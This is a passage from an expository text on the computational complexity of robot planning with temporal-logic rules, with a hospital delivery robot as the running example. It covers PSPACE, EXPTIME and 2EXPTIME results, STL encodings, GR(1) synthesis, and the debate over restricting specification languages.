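The solver now searches over pairs of one planning state and one monitor state. It starts with the initial planning state and the monitor state that results from processing it. For each action the robot can take, the solver computes the next planning state, updates the monitor with that state, and records the new pair. It discards any pair that contains `violated`. When it reaches a pair whose planning state meets the goal and whose monitor state is acceptable, the actions that led there form a compliant plan. Researchers call the set of pairs the *product*, because N planning states and M monitor states give at most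 N × M pairs.

The pairs include the history that planning states can lack. In the earlier example where disinfection wears off after an hour, the robot that has just carried waste and the one that has stood idle are now in different pairs, and only the idle robot may pick up medicine.

Each of the twenty compartments from the first section needs its own monitor. Each monitor can be in either of its two live states regardless of the states of the others, so the product can multiply the number of planning states by 2^20 = 1,048,576. A domain with 500 planning states could then produce more than 524 million pairs.

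That figure is an upper bound, and the real number can be much smaller. Suppose disinfection never wears off and only waste makes a compartment dirty. The fluent `disinfected(c)` then already determines the state of compartment c's monitor, so the product has no more reachable pairs than the domain has reachable states. The domain already had the million combinations before any rules were added. Twenty isolation rules for twenty different rooms don't enlarge the product either, because each of their monitors has only one live state. The number of rules in a specification is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to plan with. The difficulty depends on how much history a planner must track to check the rules, beyond what the planning state already records.

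### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theory measures how the worst-case time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with n, the length of the problem's description. In planning, this description includes the fluents, the actions and the formula, but not the states, which can be exponentially more numerous.

| Class | What is enough to solve every problem in the class |
|---|---|
| P | time polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ |
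| NP | polynomial time to check a proposed solution, though finding one may take longer |
| PSPACE | memory polynomial in n, however long the computation takes |
| EXPTIME | time exponential in a polynomial of n, such as 2^n |
| 2EXPTIME | time doubly exponential in a polynomial of n, such as 2^(2^n) |

A computer that performs a billion steps per second takes about 13 days to run 2^n steps when n is 50, and about 585 years to run 2^(2^n) steps when n is only 6. If a problem is *undecidable*, no program can give the right answer in every case, however much time and memory it has.

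A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. For example, a program with polynomial memory can run for at most exponential time before it repeats a state, so every PSPACE problem is also in EXPTIME. EXPTIME-complete problems have been proved to need more than polynomial time. Most researchers assume that PSPACE-complete problems do too, but nobody has proved it.

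### Temporal goals when every action has one outcome

Planning is hard even without temporal rules. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether a plan exists in STRIPS is PSPACE-complete. STRIPS is an early planning language in which actions have simple preconditions and effects and the goal describes only the final state.

Polynomial memory is enough even though the shortest plan can be exponentially long, because Bylander's procedure doesn't store the plan. With 30 fluents, that plan could have more than a billion actions. To find out whether the robot can get from state A to state B within N actions, the procedure tries every possible state as a halfway point and checks whether the robot can get from A to that state within N/2 actions, and from there to B within N/2 actions. With 30 fluents the halving goes about 30 levels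 deep, and each level stores one 30-bit halfway point, so the procedure needs about 900 bits plus some bookkeeping. However, it would take far too long to be practical. Practical planners usually store the states they have visited to save time, so they can run out of memory even on a problem that is in PSPACE.

Temporal goals leave the complexity class unchanged for the same reason. Twenty disinfection monitors multiply the number of states by about a million, but they add only 20 bits to the description of each state. The procedure then stores 50 bits at each of about 50 levels, or 2,500 bits instead of 900. In general, the automaton for an LTLf formula can have exponentially many states, but each state is a set of subformulas, which the solver can store with roughly one bit per subformula. Planning for LTLf goals is therefore PSPACE-complete when every action has one outcome, just like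 classical planning.

Preconditions, a much more basic feature of the planning language, make a bigger difference. According to Bylander, deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time if actions have no preconditions, but is PSPACE-complete if each action may have just one. Preconditions are also the simplest way to enforce a safety rule. An engineer who uses them instead of temporal logic to stay in an easier complexity class gains nothing in the worst case.

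Reasoning about LTL formulas without a planning domain is about as hard. Sistla (1983), in *Theoretical Issues in the Design and Verification of Distributed Systems*, proved that two LTL problems are PSPACE-complete. The first is satisfiability, which means deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula. The second is deciding whether a given state graph contains a path that satisfies a formula, which is the core of *model checking*, the automatic verification of a system against a formula. Sistla and Edmund Clarke published these results as a journal article in 1985.

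Both problems are NP-complete if "eventually" is the only temporal operator. Adding "next" raises them to PSPACE-complete, as does using "until" instead. But satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete for a more expressive logic that Wolper designed to state properties such as "at every even step". Sistla called the result surprising because some of these logics are more expressive than others.

The return rule shows even more clearly that expressivity and computational difficulty don't always increase together. CTL can express `AG EF dock`, which LTL cannot, yet checking a CTL formula on a given state graph takes polynomial time, while the corresponding problem for LTL is PSPACE-complete. To check the return rule, an algorithm can mark the dock, then mark every state from which some action leads to a marked state, and repeat until nothing changes. The rule holds if every state the robot can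 reach is marked. This advantage is more limited for a planner because the graph itself can have a billion states when the domain has 30 fluents.

### When the environment chooses the outcome

If a fire door may open or jam, the planner can no longer pick one trace and rely on it. The robot needs a strategy that satisfies the formula whether the door opens or jams, and finding one is called *synthesis*. Researchers usually treat synthesis as a game in which the robot chooses actions and an opponent, "the environment", chooses their outcomes.

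De Giacomo and Vardi solve the game backwards. They start with the states in which the robot has already won, then repeatedly add every state where the robot has an action that leads to a state already in the set, whatever the outcome, until there are no more to add. Suppose the robot is in a corridor and has to reach a ward. It can use the fire door, which may jam and leave it in the corridor, or walk through a lift lobby, from which it always gets to the ward. The first round adds the lift lobby, and the second adds the corridor, because the robot can go from there to the lobby. The winning strategy does not use the fire door, although a planner that assumed the door would open would choose it as the shorter route.

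This computation takes time linear in the number of game states. Constructing the game is harder because its automaton must be *deterministic*, meaning that the trace so far always leads to exactly one state. The disinfection monitor is already deterministic, but some other short formulas are harder to translate into deterministic automata.

Suppose an auditor wants the robot to have tested its brakes exactly k steps before the end of its trace. A nondeterministic automaton can guess at some brake test that k steps remain, then count them down to check. This takes k+2 states, one for waiting and k+1 for the countdown. If every action has one outcome, guessing causes no problem, because the planner controls the whole trace and can search for a plan and a correct guess together.

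If a door may jam, the robot might guess that ten steps remain and then need twelve. It has to follow all possible guesses at once, which means remembering at which of the last k+1 instants it tested its brakes. There are 2^(k+1) possibilities, and a deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each. If two histories differ at one of those instants, both can be extended in the same way until that instant lies exactly k steps before the end. One trace then complies and the other doesn't, so the automaton must have been in different states after the two histories.

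| k | Nondeterministic states | Deterministic states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 12 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 22 | 2,097,152 |

Translating a formula into a nondeterministic automaton can produce exponentially many states, because each state is a set of subformulas. Making that automaton deterministic can cause a second exponential increase, because each new state is a set of the old ones, so m states can become 2^m. Five subformulas can therefore become 32 states and then more than 4 billion. In the brake example, only the second step causes exponential growth, because the formula has to include all k "next" operators and so is about as long as the countdown.

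Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, and De Giacomo and Vardi proved the same for LTLf and LDLf. *Synthesis of Trigger Properties* cites a result by Rosner that some temporal specifications can only be met by programs of at least doubly exponential size. For those specifications, any algorithm would need at least doubly exponential time just to write down the program.

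The note *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016) claimed a lower complexity for synthesis over finite traces. Alberto Camacho withdrew it about two months after it appeared, and the 2EXPTIME result still holds.

### The question matters as much as the logic

Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recalls that early work on synthesis overlooked the environment. Around 1981, Wolper and E. Allen Emerson independently concluded that a system could implement a specification exactly when some behaviour satisfied it. This is true only if the environment cooperates. For example, a hospital rule might require a robot to unlock its tray exactly when a nurse will arrive at the next step. Many traces satisfy this rule, but a robot that doesn't control the nurse would have to know in advance whether the nurse will arrive. Pnueli says that the doubly exponential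 complexity of handling a hostile environment discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

In planning, the effects of the goal language and of uncertainty can be separated:

| | Goal about the final state | LTLf goal |
|---|---|---|
| Every action has one outcome | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Actions may have several outcomes | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete in the domain, 2EXPTIME-complete in the formula |

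The bottom-right entry comes from *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, in which De Giacomo and Rubin separate the complexity due to the domain from the complexity due to the formula. It applies both to plans that must succeed whatever happens and to plans that may retry an action, assuming, for example, that a door that can open will not jam forever. De Giacomo and Vardi explain that one exponential is enough for ordinary final-state goals because the automaton for "eventually reach the goal" is tiny and the planning domain is already deterministic in the relevant sense, since the state and the observed outcome determine the next state.

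The separate measurements are encouraging for the hospital because only the formula can cause the second exponential, and the hospital's formulas are short even if its domain is large. The disinfection rule adds two live states whether or not the doors jam. A hospital that moves from a building with reliable doors to one without should therefore worry more about the number of planning states than about its temporal rules, unless one of those rules resembles the auditor's.

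### Numbers, clocks and several traces

Some extensions go beyond all of these classes. *Numeric planning* lets an action read and change numbers as well as true-or-false fluents. Lauer, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Malte Helmert in *PSPACE Planning With Expressivity Beyond STRIPS*, which shows that plan existence is undecidable for numeric planning in general. A planning problem can simulate any computer program if it has two counters that can grow without limit and actions that test whether a counter is zero. A solver that could always decide whether a plan exists could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

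A battery that shows a whole number from 0 to 100 does not cause this problem, since seven true-or-false fluents can represent it. Even unlimited counters do not always cause it. Lauer and colleagues prove that planning stays in PSPACE if numbers appear only in the goal and actions only add, subtract or assign constants. The danger count described in the first section fits this pattern if each conditional increase becomes a separate action, because the total is checked only at the end. A rule that the robot may enter a ward only while its total is below some limit would use the number in a precondition, so their result would not cover a problem with that rule.

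Timing constraints can also cause undecidability. Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger proved in the early 1990s that satisfiability is undecidable for metric temporal logic over dense time if formulas can specify exact delays and the trace has no time limit. A formula can require every event to recur exactly one minute later, and dense time allows any number of events within a minute. One minute of the trace can therefore encode a computer's entire memory, and the next minute can encode that memory after one more step of computation. Requiring an event "within ten minutes" is less likely to cause undecidability than requiring it "exactly ten minutes later", although the two formulas differ only in the interval.

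The privacy rule from the previous section, which compares the robot's routes for different drugs, adds a different kind of difficulty. A solver can check the rule by pairing two copies of the robot and looking for two runs with the same public orders but different positions. A system with 1,000 states then has up to 1,000,000 pairs of states, which is manageable. The second copy is the main source of extra computation.

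The weaker privacy rule, which lets the robot vary its route, is harder to plan for even though it forbids less. For every two traces it requires a third that combines them, so the solver has to track all the candidates for the third trace. This again requires sets of states, which adds another exponential. Each further switch between "for every trace" and "there is a trace" can add one more. Sistla had found a similar pattern for an extension of LTL with quantifiers over propositions, where the memory required grows with the number of such switches. Bernd Finkbeiner and Christopher Hahn proved in 2016 that even with a single switch, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary HyperLTL formula of the form "for every trace there is a trace" is satisfiable.

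### Counting binary variables for STL

A solver planning with signal temporal logic (STL) usually cannot list the states, because positions and speeds vary continuously. *Sampling-Based Planning Under STL Specifications* (Marchesini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding a trajectory that satisfies a general STL formula is NP-hard, and that the typical approach is *mixed-integer linear programming*. A mixed-integer linear program consists of linear equations and inequalities in which only some variables must be whole numbers. In an STL encoding, most of these are *binary variables*, which are 0 or 1 and record which parts of the formula hold at each moment.

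Suppose the robot has ten seconds to reach a ward while keeping its distance from one nurse, whose path it knows. The planner samples the trajectory once per second, which gives 11 samples. A circle around the nurse is not a linear constraint, so the engineer replaces it with a square that extends one metre in each direction. At each sample t, the robot has to be east, west, north or south of the square. If the robot's east–west coordinate is x_t and the nurse's is a_t, the condition for "east" is

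`x_t ≥ a_t + 1 − M(1 − e_t)`,

where `e_t` is a binary variable and M is a large number, such as 1,000 metres. If `e_t` is 1, the last term disappears and the robot must be at least a metre east of the nurse. If `e_t` is 0, the robot only has to be to the right of a point almost a kilometre away, so the inequality has no effect. Three similar inequalities cover the other directions, and a further one requires at least one of the four binary variables to be 1. Arrival in the ward takes one more binary variable per sample, and at least one of those must be 1.

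The total is 11 × 4 + 11 = 55 binary variables, with 2^55 (about 36 quadrillion) possible combinations. With five people instead of one, it is 11 × 20 + 11 = 231. A ten-minute delivery past five people requires 601 samples and 12,621 binary variables, although only one number in the formula has increased. Other encodings can use fewer variables, and solvers rule out large groups of combinations without trying them. But the robot can pass each person on either side, and the binary variables encode that choice because the average of a path on the left and a path on the right goes straight through the person.

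The square also excludes positions that the staff would accept. A robot 0.9 metres east and 0.9 metres north of the nurse is about 1.27 metres away from her but still inside the square. The solver's encoding is therefore over-constrained, even though the STL formula is correct.

Marchesini and colleagues report that these programs often require too much computation for real-time planning, and that the approach scales poorly with the duration of the task and the number of quantities that describe the robot. Their own method gives up some of STL's expressivity for speed.

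### Worst-case classes and running times

A problem's complexity class is a poor substitute for timing a solver on it. The STL problem, once written as a mixed-integer program, is in NP, which is contained in PSPACE, so by class alone it should be easier than classical planning, which is PSPACE-complete. Yet robotics researchers regard it as too slow for real-time use, whereas planners have solved PSPACE-complete problems for decades. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a moving robot may need a new trajectory several times a second, while a delivery planner can often take a minute.

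Synthesis gives a better comparison because LTL and LTLf synthesis are both 2EXPTIME-complete but differ in practical performance. In 2015, De Giacomo and Vardi wrote that virtually no tools existed for LTL synthesis, which uses infinite traces, because there were no good algorithms for making the automata deterministic. They expected effective tools for LTLf, which uses finite traces, because the textbook construction is enough there. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) reported that such tools had been developed and described their scalability as unprecedented in synthesis. One way to avoid the difficult step for infinite traces is bounded synthesis, which *Reactive Synthesis* describes and which does not translate the formula into a deterministic automaton.

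The gap between theory and practice is even larger in verification. The tool MONA checks specifications in a second-order logic whose worst-case running time is *non-elementary*, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds it. According to *Synthesis of Trigger Properties*, MONA still verifies many specifications.

Complexity classes sometimes do match solver performance. In *hierarchical task network planning*, a domain modeller supplies recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. Plan existence is undecidable if the recipes may leave the order of subtasks partly open, and in EXPTIME if they fix it completely. Lauer and colleagues note that in the most recent International Planning Competition they had results for, planners were clearly better at solving the fully ordered problems. The competition results cannot show how much of this gap is due to the complexity class,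 because a fixed order also leaves a planner with fewer alternatives to try on easy problems.

In other cases, the mismatch arises partly because the hardest problems in a class can be very unlike the ones people want to solve. Bylander's proof turns the steps of an arbitrary computation into planning actions, and the resulting plans can be exponentially long. Hospital deliveries need much shorter plans. If the hospital accepts only plans of up to 200 actions, and every action has one outcome, the problem drops from PSPACE to NP, because a solver can check a proposed plan against the domain and an LTLf formula in polynomial time. The solver may still have to search many plans to find a good one, and whether that takes a second or an hour depends on the hospital's map, the search strategy and how much history the rules require the solver to track.

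## Should a specification language be restricted?

If a construct can make solving much harder, a language designer can leave it out. In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers in *knowledge representation*, which studies how to store facts so that a program can reason from them, debated whether designers should do this. Their arguments also apply to planners, where the stored facts are a domain description and a safety specification.

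### The case for a limited language

*A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) considers a program that stores sentences and works out whether another sentence follows from them. If the sentences may use all of first-order logic, no algorithm can answer every such question. Without quantifiers, the problem becomes solvable, but probably not in reasonable time in the worst case.

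A mathematician working on an open problem can wait months for a reasoning program and redirect it when it gets stuck. But a robot may need to know whether it is raining before it can act, and it should not stall on such a small question. Levesque and Brachman conclude that a reasoning service used by other programs must be dependable both in its answers and in the time and memory it uses.

They reject two easier remedies. The first is faster programs and computers, which help but guarantee nothing, and good average speed is hard to promise when nobody can characterise the average question. The second is a time limit, which guarantees an answer because the program can reply "unknown" when time runs out. But what the program can deduce then depends on how a particular theorem prover works as well as on what the sentences mean. If the language itself is limited, the user can still work out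 exactly which conclusions the service should reach.

An easily overlooked drawback of this limitation is that it can force an author to specify details they don't know. Levesque and Brachman observe that extra expressive power often lets an author leave things unsaid. A hospital may know that an infectious patient is in room 12 or room 14, but not which. First-order logic can state exactly that, but an ordinary database can only list the rooms that are infectious, so somebody has to enter one room, both or neither. Entering both over-constrains the robot, and entering neither under-constrains it. The advantage of the database is that it can answer queries by looking up and counting entries, without reasoning through the two cases.

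### One construct that changes everything

Levesque and Brachman make the trade-off concrete with two small languages for describing types of things. The larger one, FL, has four constructs:

| Construct | What it describes |
|---|---|
| `(AND s t)` | things that are both s and t |
| `(ALL a t)` | things whose every a is a t |
| `(SOME a)` | things that have at least one a |
| `(RESTR a t)` | the relation a, counting only those a's that are t |

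The smaller language, FL⁻, lacks `RESTR`. In both languages, the program has to decide *subsumption*, or whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. For instance, "hospital whose wards are all inspected" subsumes "hospital whose wards are all inspected and quiet".

In FL⁻, it is easy to check whether one description is more general than another. The algorithm removes nested `AND`s and merges `ALL` requirements about the same relation. It then looks in the more specific description for a match for each part of the more general one. The time this takes grows at most with the square of the descriptions' length.

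Adding `RESTR` breaks this method. Suppose a hospital fits both of these descriptions:

`(ALL (RESTR ward (SOME (RESTR patient infectious))) inspected)`

`(ALL (RESTR ward (ALL (RESTR patient infectious) isolated)) inspected)`

According to the first, every ward with an infectious patient is inspected. According to the second, every ward whose infectious patients are all isolated is inspected. Together they imply `(ALL ward inspected)`, because the second also covers every ward without an infectious patient, where "all its infectious patients are isolated" is trivially true.

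Neither description alone implies the conclusion, so an algorithm that compares one part at a time misses it. The algorithm has to reason by cases, even though FL has neither "or" nor "not". With twenty kinds of patient instead of one, there can be 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of cases.

In their proof, Levesque and Brachman translate propositional formulas into FL so that one formula implies another exactly when one description subsumes the other. A fast subsumption test for FL would therefore also quickly decide whether a propositional formula is true in every case, and researchers strongly doubt that any algorithm can do that.

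The result supports Levesque and Brachman's modest conclusion that designers should look for "crossover points", where a small change in a language completely changes its computational difficulty. FL and FL⁻ lie on either side of one, and a designer looking only at the grammar would probably not have guessed that `RESTR` was the source of the difficulty. Levesque and Brachman do not recommend a single best language or regard speed as more important than expressivity.

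### The missing constructs come back

In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, Doyle and Patil (1991) object to a stronger claim, which they call the restricted language thesis and attribute to Levesque and Brachman. The thesis is that a general-purpose system should omit every construct that prevents it from classifying concepts correctly in an acceptable worst-case time. A system classifies a concept by using subsumption to find its place among the concepts already stored.

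Their objections come largely from experience with NIKL, a system whose restricted language for defining concepts cannot express many ordinary definitions. In one of their examples, a person is at risk of infection if they are in contact with someone who is infected or at risk. This definition needs an "or" and refers to itself, and NIKL supports neither.

Users who need such a concept have two options, and Doyle and Patil find both unsatisfactory. One is to build the missing construct outside the language. Doyle and Patil describe two medical programs, XPLAIN and ABEL, that originally shared a notion of causality and some software, including the English text generator. When researchers rebuilt both programs in NIKL, different people invented different ways to represent the same causal knowledge, which NIKL couldn't express, so the programs could no longer share that software.

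The other option is to enter the concept as a *primitive*, a name without a definition. Some primitives are unavoidable because nobody can define a concept like "cat" exactly. But a restricted language also forces users to enter "fake" primitives, concepts that have definitions the language can't express. The program then can't recognise an instance from its properties. In the NIKL version of ABEL, fewer than a third of the concepts could be classified. The rest include some that nobody could have defined in any language, so the restriction is not responsible for all of them.

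Some constructs caused a less visible problem. NIKL let users declare that two concepts exclude each other and together cover a third, but its classifier ignored these declarations. If an engineer defined "unhappy" as every emotional state other than "happy", NIKL would accept the definition and then merge "unhappy" with "emotional state". When a language rejects a construct, the user at least learns that there is a problem.

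Doyle and Patil also question worst-case time as a standard. NIKL's classifier could take exponential time, but it was fast in practice, partly because the many primitives left it little to search. They would rather have an expressive language and a service users can interrupt, even if some answers are late or missing. They point out that answers usually lose value gradually as they get later, and that development time matters too. They suggest limiting troublesome constructs instead of omitting them. English speakers can understand clauses nested three or four deep, and a grammar that allows this depth is still easy to process. A specification language might similarly allow a few short "or" clauses.

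Their evidence comes from a handful of projects, and they don't measure how much time developers lost or how many errors the workarounds caused. Still, a complexity proof cannot provide this kind of evidence, because such a proof covers only what happens inside the solver.

### Both arguments on the hospital robot

Levesque and Brachman's argument is strong when the hospital robot has to replan away from the dock. At the dock, an interrupted search only delays the robot. If the robot is standing in a fire-exit doorway, it may have to move before the search has finished. An interruptible planner is therefore safe only if the robot always has something safe to do without a new plan. Even then, a delay can matter a great deal. Painkillers are still useful if they arrive three minutes late, but a resuscitation drug may not be.

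Doyle and Patil's objection applies to the return rule. The battery rule from the first section is a workaround that allows some traces it should forbid and forbids some it should allow. The fluent `can-return` is a fake primitive if someone sets its value outside the planning domain. The planner can then enforce `G can-return`, but it cannot deduce that entering a storeroom with a self-locking door makes the fluent false. If one supplier calculates `can-return` from the battery and another from the floor plan, the same formula means something different on each robot.

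But an added fluent does not have to lose meaning. The `even` fluent in the brake rule works because the domain description specifies exactly how every action changes it. The states of a monitor are just as well defined. The engineer could also calculate `can-return` properly, using the marking algorithm that checked the return rule in the previous section. If the robot has only a few thousand combinations of position, battery level and door state, a computer can do this once and store the results. This calculation happens outside the solver but still takes little computing time, and the fluent is correct as long as the model of the building is.

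A strict polynomial worst-case limit would exclude nearly all planners, because deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete even in classical planning. Designers of planning languages therefore usually aim only to avoid the most computationally demanding step of a method, or to add expressivity without leaving the complexity class of classical planning.

### GR(1): promises in return for assumptions

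*Generalized reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1), avoids an expensive step in synthesis. Roderick Bloem and colleagues describe it in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, published in 2012. General LTL synthesis can take doubly exponential time. A GR(1) specification separates what the environment is assumed to do from what the system guarantees, and both sides may contain only three kinds of condition:

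- conditions on the initial state
- conditions on each step, which relate a state to the next one
- recurring conditions of the form `G F p`, meaning that p holds again and again forever

The recurring conditions have to fit into a single implication:

`(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)`.

For the robot, a₁ might be "the fire door is open", while g₁ and g₂ are "at the dock" and "in ward 5". The isolation rule is a condition on each step, and so is the disinfection rule once the engineer adds a fluent for the state of its monitor.

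The algorithm solves the resulting game with three nested loops. The innermost loop finds states where the robot can wait because an assumption is failing, for example because a fire door stays shut. The middle loop adds states from which the robot can force progress towards its current goal. The outer loop removes states from which the robot could reach one goal but not continue to the next. Each loop only adds states or only removes them, so it needs at most N rounds in a game with N states, and the three together take time proportional to N³.

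This is polynomial in the number of states but not in the length of the description. With thirty fluents, N³ can exceed 10^27. Practical tools depend on compact representations of large sets of states, which often make the calculation much shorter. Bloem and colleagues used their method to synthesise hardware controllers, including an arbiter for a widely used ARM communication bus.

GR(1) excludes specifications with several separate bargains. Suppose door A leads to ward A and door B to ward B. The hospital wants the robot to keep visiting each ward as long as that ward's door keeps opening, which takes two implications. GR(1) allows only one, so the engineer has to pool the assumptions:

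`(G F doorA ∧ G F doorB) → (G F wardA ∧ G F wardB)`.

If door B jams forever, the pooled formula no longer requires the robot to visit ward A either.

A robot can also satisfy the formula by making an assumption false. If the engineer assumes that a corridor will be clear infinitely often, the robot can park there and never visit a ward. Under Bloem and colleagues' semantics, the robot must still meet the conditions on each step, such as avoiding the isolation room. But if the environment breaks one of its own step conditions, for example because a door opens that the engineer assumed would stay locked, the synthesised strategy guarantees nothing from then on.

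### A smaller STL for planning in seconds

Some planners restrict STL to avoid the binary variables that make mixed-integer programs slow. Marchesini and colleagues allow only clauses about a single region, such as "eventually be in region A" or "always return to region A within 100 seconds". A clause can have one temporal operator or one nested in another. The engineer can join clauses with "and", can use "or" only between complete lists of clauses, and cannot use "not".

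A linear program without binary variables converts such a formula into a region that changes over time. Every trajectory that stays inside this region satisfies the formula. The planner then builds a tree of random trajectories inside the region, discards those that hit obstacles, and keeps improving the best one.

The researchers tested the method on a robot that visits three areas and returns to a charging station, and on a spacecraft that inspects the International Space Station from four positions. They ran each search 100 times on a laptop processor. Computing the region took 0.019 seconds for the robot and 0.024 seconds for the spacecraft. The search then took about 1.4 seconds on average to find a first trajectory for the robot and 3.8 seconds for the spacecraft, and about 3 and 6 seconds to find the best one. These times are short for a spacecraft mission that lasts about an hour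 and a half. The researchers didn't run a mixed-integer solver on the same two tasks, so the experiments don't show how much time the restriction saves.

The restriction on "or" matters if the hospital has two docks and the robot must recharge at one of them every 20 minutes for an hour. The natural formula is

`G_[0,60] F_[0,20] (dock1 ∨ dock2)`,

but its "or" is inside the temporal operators. The closest formula in the fragment is

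`(G_[0,60] F_[0,20] dock1) ∨ (G_[0,60] F_[0,20] dock2)`,

which commits the robot to the same dock for the whole hour. If its deliveries take it from one end of the building to the other, the planner may find no plan, although using both docks would work.

The delivery rule also falls outside the fragment, since "if there is a request" implies an "or" (either there is no request, or the delivery must be made in time). The engineer can require delivery within ten minutes of a request whose time is known, but has to start a new planning problem for each unexpected request.

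Marchesini and colleagues argue that leaving out "not" is a minor restriction, because the search rejects trajectories that enter unsafe areas. This does keep the robot out of those areas, but it moves the avoidance rules out of the formula. The best formula for the robot that visited three areas had a robustness score of 0.12, but the score doesn't account for obstacles, so a trajectory with a good score can still pass very close to one.

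A simpler specification language also leaves some of the exponential growth in place, because the linear program checks every corner of the space of possible states, and each additional state variable doubles the number of corners. By the researchers' formula, the spacecraft, with six state variables, three inputs and four tasks, needs at least 3,104 program variables. A linear system with 14 state variables and seven inputs would need more than 1.8 million for four tasks.

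### Counting actions and leaving recipes unordered

Lauer and colleagues look for languages that can express more than classical planning without leaving its complexity class. One useful addition is a limit on how often actions occur. A hospital that handles controlled drugs might require that every ampoule the robot takes from the pharmacy is either delivered or returned:

`take = deliver + return`,

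where each word stands for the number of times the action occurs in the plan. Classical planning cannot state this for an unlimited number of ampoules. It has a fixed number of states, and a count without an upper limit needs infinitely many.

Lauer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan exists remains PSPACE-complete with such constraints. The counts never affect whether an action can be taken, so whenever the robot returns to an earlier true-or-false state, it can repeat the loop it has just completed. The problem is then to choose how often to repeat each loop so that the totals are right. An older result about integer linear programs implies that if any choice works, there is one that works with at most exponentially many repetitions of each loop. A procedure can therefore guess the plan one action at a time, remembering only the current state and the counts.

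The researchers prove the same for two more general ways to constrain the counts. One allows "or" between constraints, and the other uses a grammar to describe the allowed combinations of counts. All three keep the complexity low by checking the totals only at the end. A rule that the robot must never have more than three ampoules on board must hold at every moment of the plan, but the engineer can still express it with a few ordinary fluents because three is a fixed limit.

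Their most practical proposal is to leave subtasks unordered in the recipes of hierarchical task network planning. Deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete, which improves on the EXPTIME bound for fully ordered recipes. Engineers can still enforce an order through preconditions. For example, a hospital's recipe for preparing a sterile tray would list "disinfect" and "open the pack" in no particular order, but if the engineer makes `disinfected` a precondition of opening the pack, every valid plan disinfects first.

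Doyle and Patil might call this a workaround, although the meaning stays in the domain description, where the planner can use it. Lauer and colleagues argue for moving towards unordered recipes, partly because planners could then reuse techniques from classical planning. They support their argument with proofs and do not time any planners. In a hospital with thousands of ordering requirements, the extra preconditions might slow the planner down, or engineers might forget some of them.

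### Patterns for people who write formulas

Other restrictions are meant to help the people who write and read specifications. In 1999, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a study of property patterns for software verification, the origin of the Specification Patterns catalogue used in the first section. An engineer chooses a pattern, such as "absence" or "response", and a scope, such as "globally" or "between Q and R", and the catalogue supplies the formula. The researchers collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, and 511 of them (92 per cent) matched a pattern. "Response", "universality" and "absence" covered about four fifths of the collection.

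This is good evidence that most specifications are variations on a few ideas. We can learn little about errors from it, because the study counted specifications that fit the patterns and didn't compare engineers who used the patterns with engineers who wrote their own formulas. The sample may also over-represent simple properties, because someone who cannot express a rule in temporal logic probably leaves it out of the specification.

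Claudio Menghi and colleagues later developed a catalogue for mobile robots, *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*. They derived 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. Their catalogue distinguishes several meanings of an instruction as simple as "visit ward 1, then ward 2":

| Pattern | Meaning | Wards visited: 2, 1, 2 | Wards visited: 1, dock, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
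| sequenced visit | ward 2 is visited at some point after ward 1 | allowed | allowed |
| ordered visit | in addition, ward 2 is not visited before ward 1 | forbidden | allowed |
| strict ordered visit | in addition, ward 1 is not visited again before ward 2 | forbidden | forbidden |

An engineer writing a formula from scratch could easily choose one of these meanings without noticing the other two. The catalogue presents all three side by side, so the engineer can ask the staff which one the hospital wants.

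PDDL3, an extension of the standard planning language, also offers a fixed list of constraints on the trace instead of all of LTL. For authors who would rather not see formulas, there is structured English. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, accepts sentences with fixed fields for the scope, condition, component, timing and response, and translates them into temporal logic. The disinfection rule could be written as:

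*When waste the robot shall until disinfected satisfy !medicine.*

Here `!` means "not". FRET's "until" also covers the case where disinfection never happens, so the engineer doesn't have to choose between until and weak until. But the sentence contains another choice that is easy to miss. In FRET, "when" applies at the moment a condition becomes true, while "whenever" applies at every moment it holds. Suppose the robot passes through a disinfection station while still carrying a waste bag, and the bag contaminates it again:

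| Instant | waste | disinfected | medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes |

With "when", the obligation starts at instant 1 and ends at instant 2, so the contaminated robot may pick up medicine. With "whenever", a new obligation starts at instant 3, and the trace violates the rule. Most nurses would think the two sentences mean the same thing, whereas with a formula they would at least have known they needed help to understand it.

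Patterns and structured English probably prevent some mistakes, such as choosing the wrong "until" operator or forgetting the `X` in "enter the operating wing at most once". But an engineer can still pick the wrong pattern or describe an action's effects incorrectly, and the coverage figures don't measure how often that happens. Experiments that count people's errors, covered in a later section, are better evidence.

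These restrictions are also easier to work around than those built into a solver. An engineer can write a formula by hand for a rule that fits no pattern and use patterns for the rest, but if the solver accepts only a fragment of the language, the engineer has to rewrite the rule, add fluents or find another solver. Patterns based on LTL formulas don't help with the return rule, because LTL can't express it.

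## How are temporal rules turned into ordinary planning problems?

Many planners accept only goals about the final state, so they cannot take the disinfection rule as a temporal formula. *Compilation* rewrites the planning problem into one they can handle. A compiler adds fluents that record the parts of the past a rule depends on, then changes the actions and sometimes the goal so that only compliant plans solve the new problem. An ordinary planner solves it, and a final step removes any bookkeeping actions from the plan. Because the rule's monitor is now part of the domain description, the hospital can switch planners without rewriting its rules.

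### The disinfection rule compiled by hand

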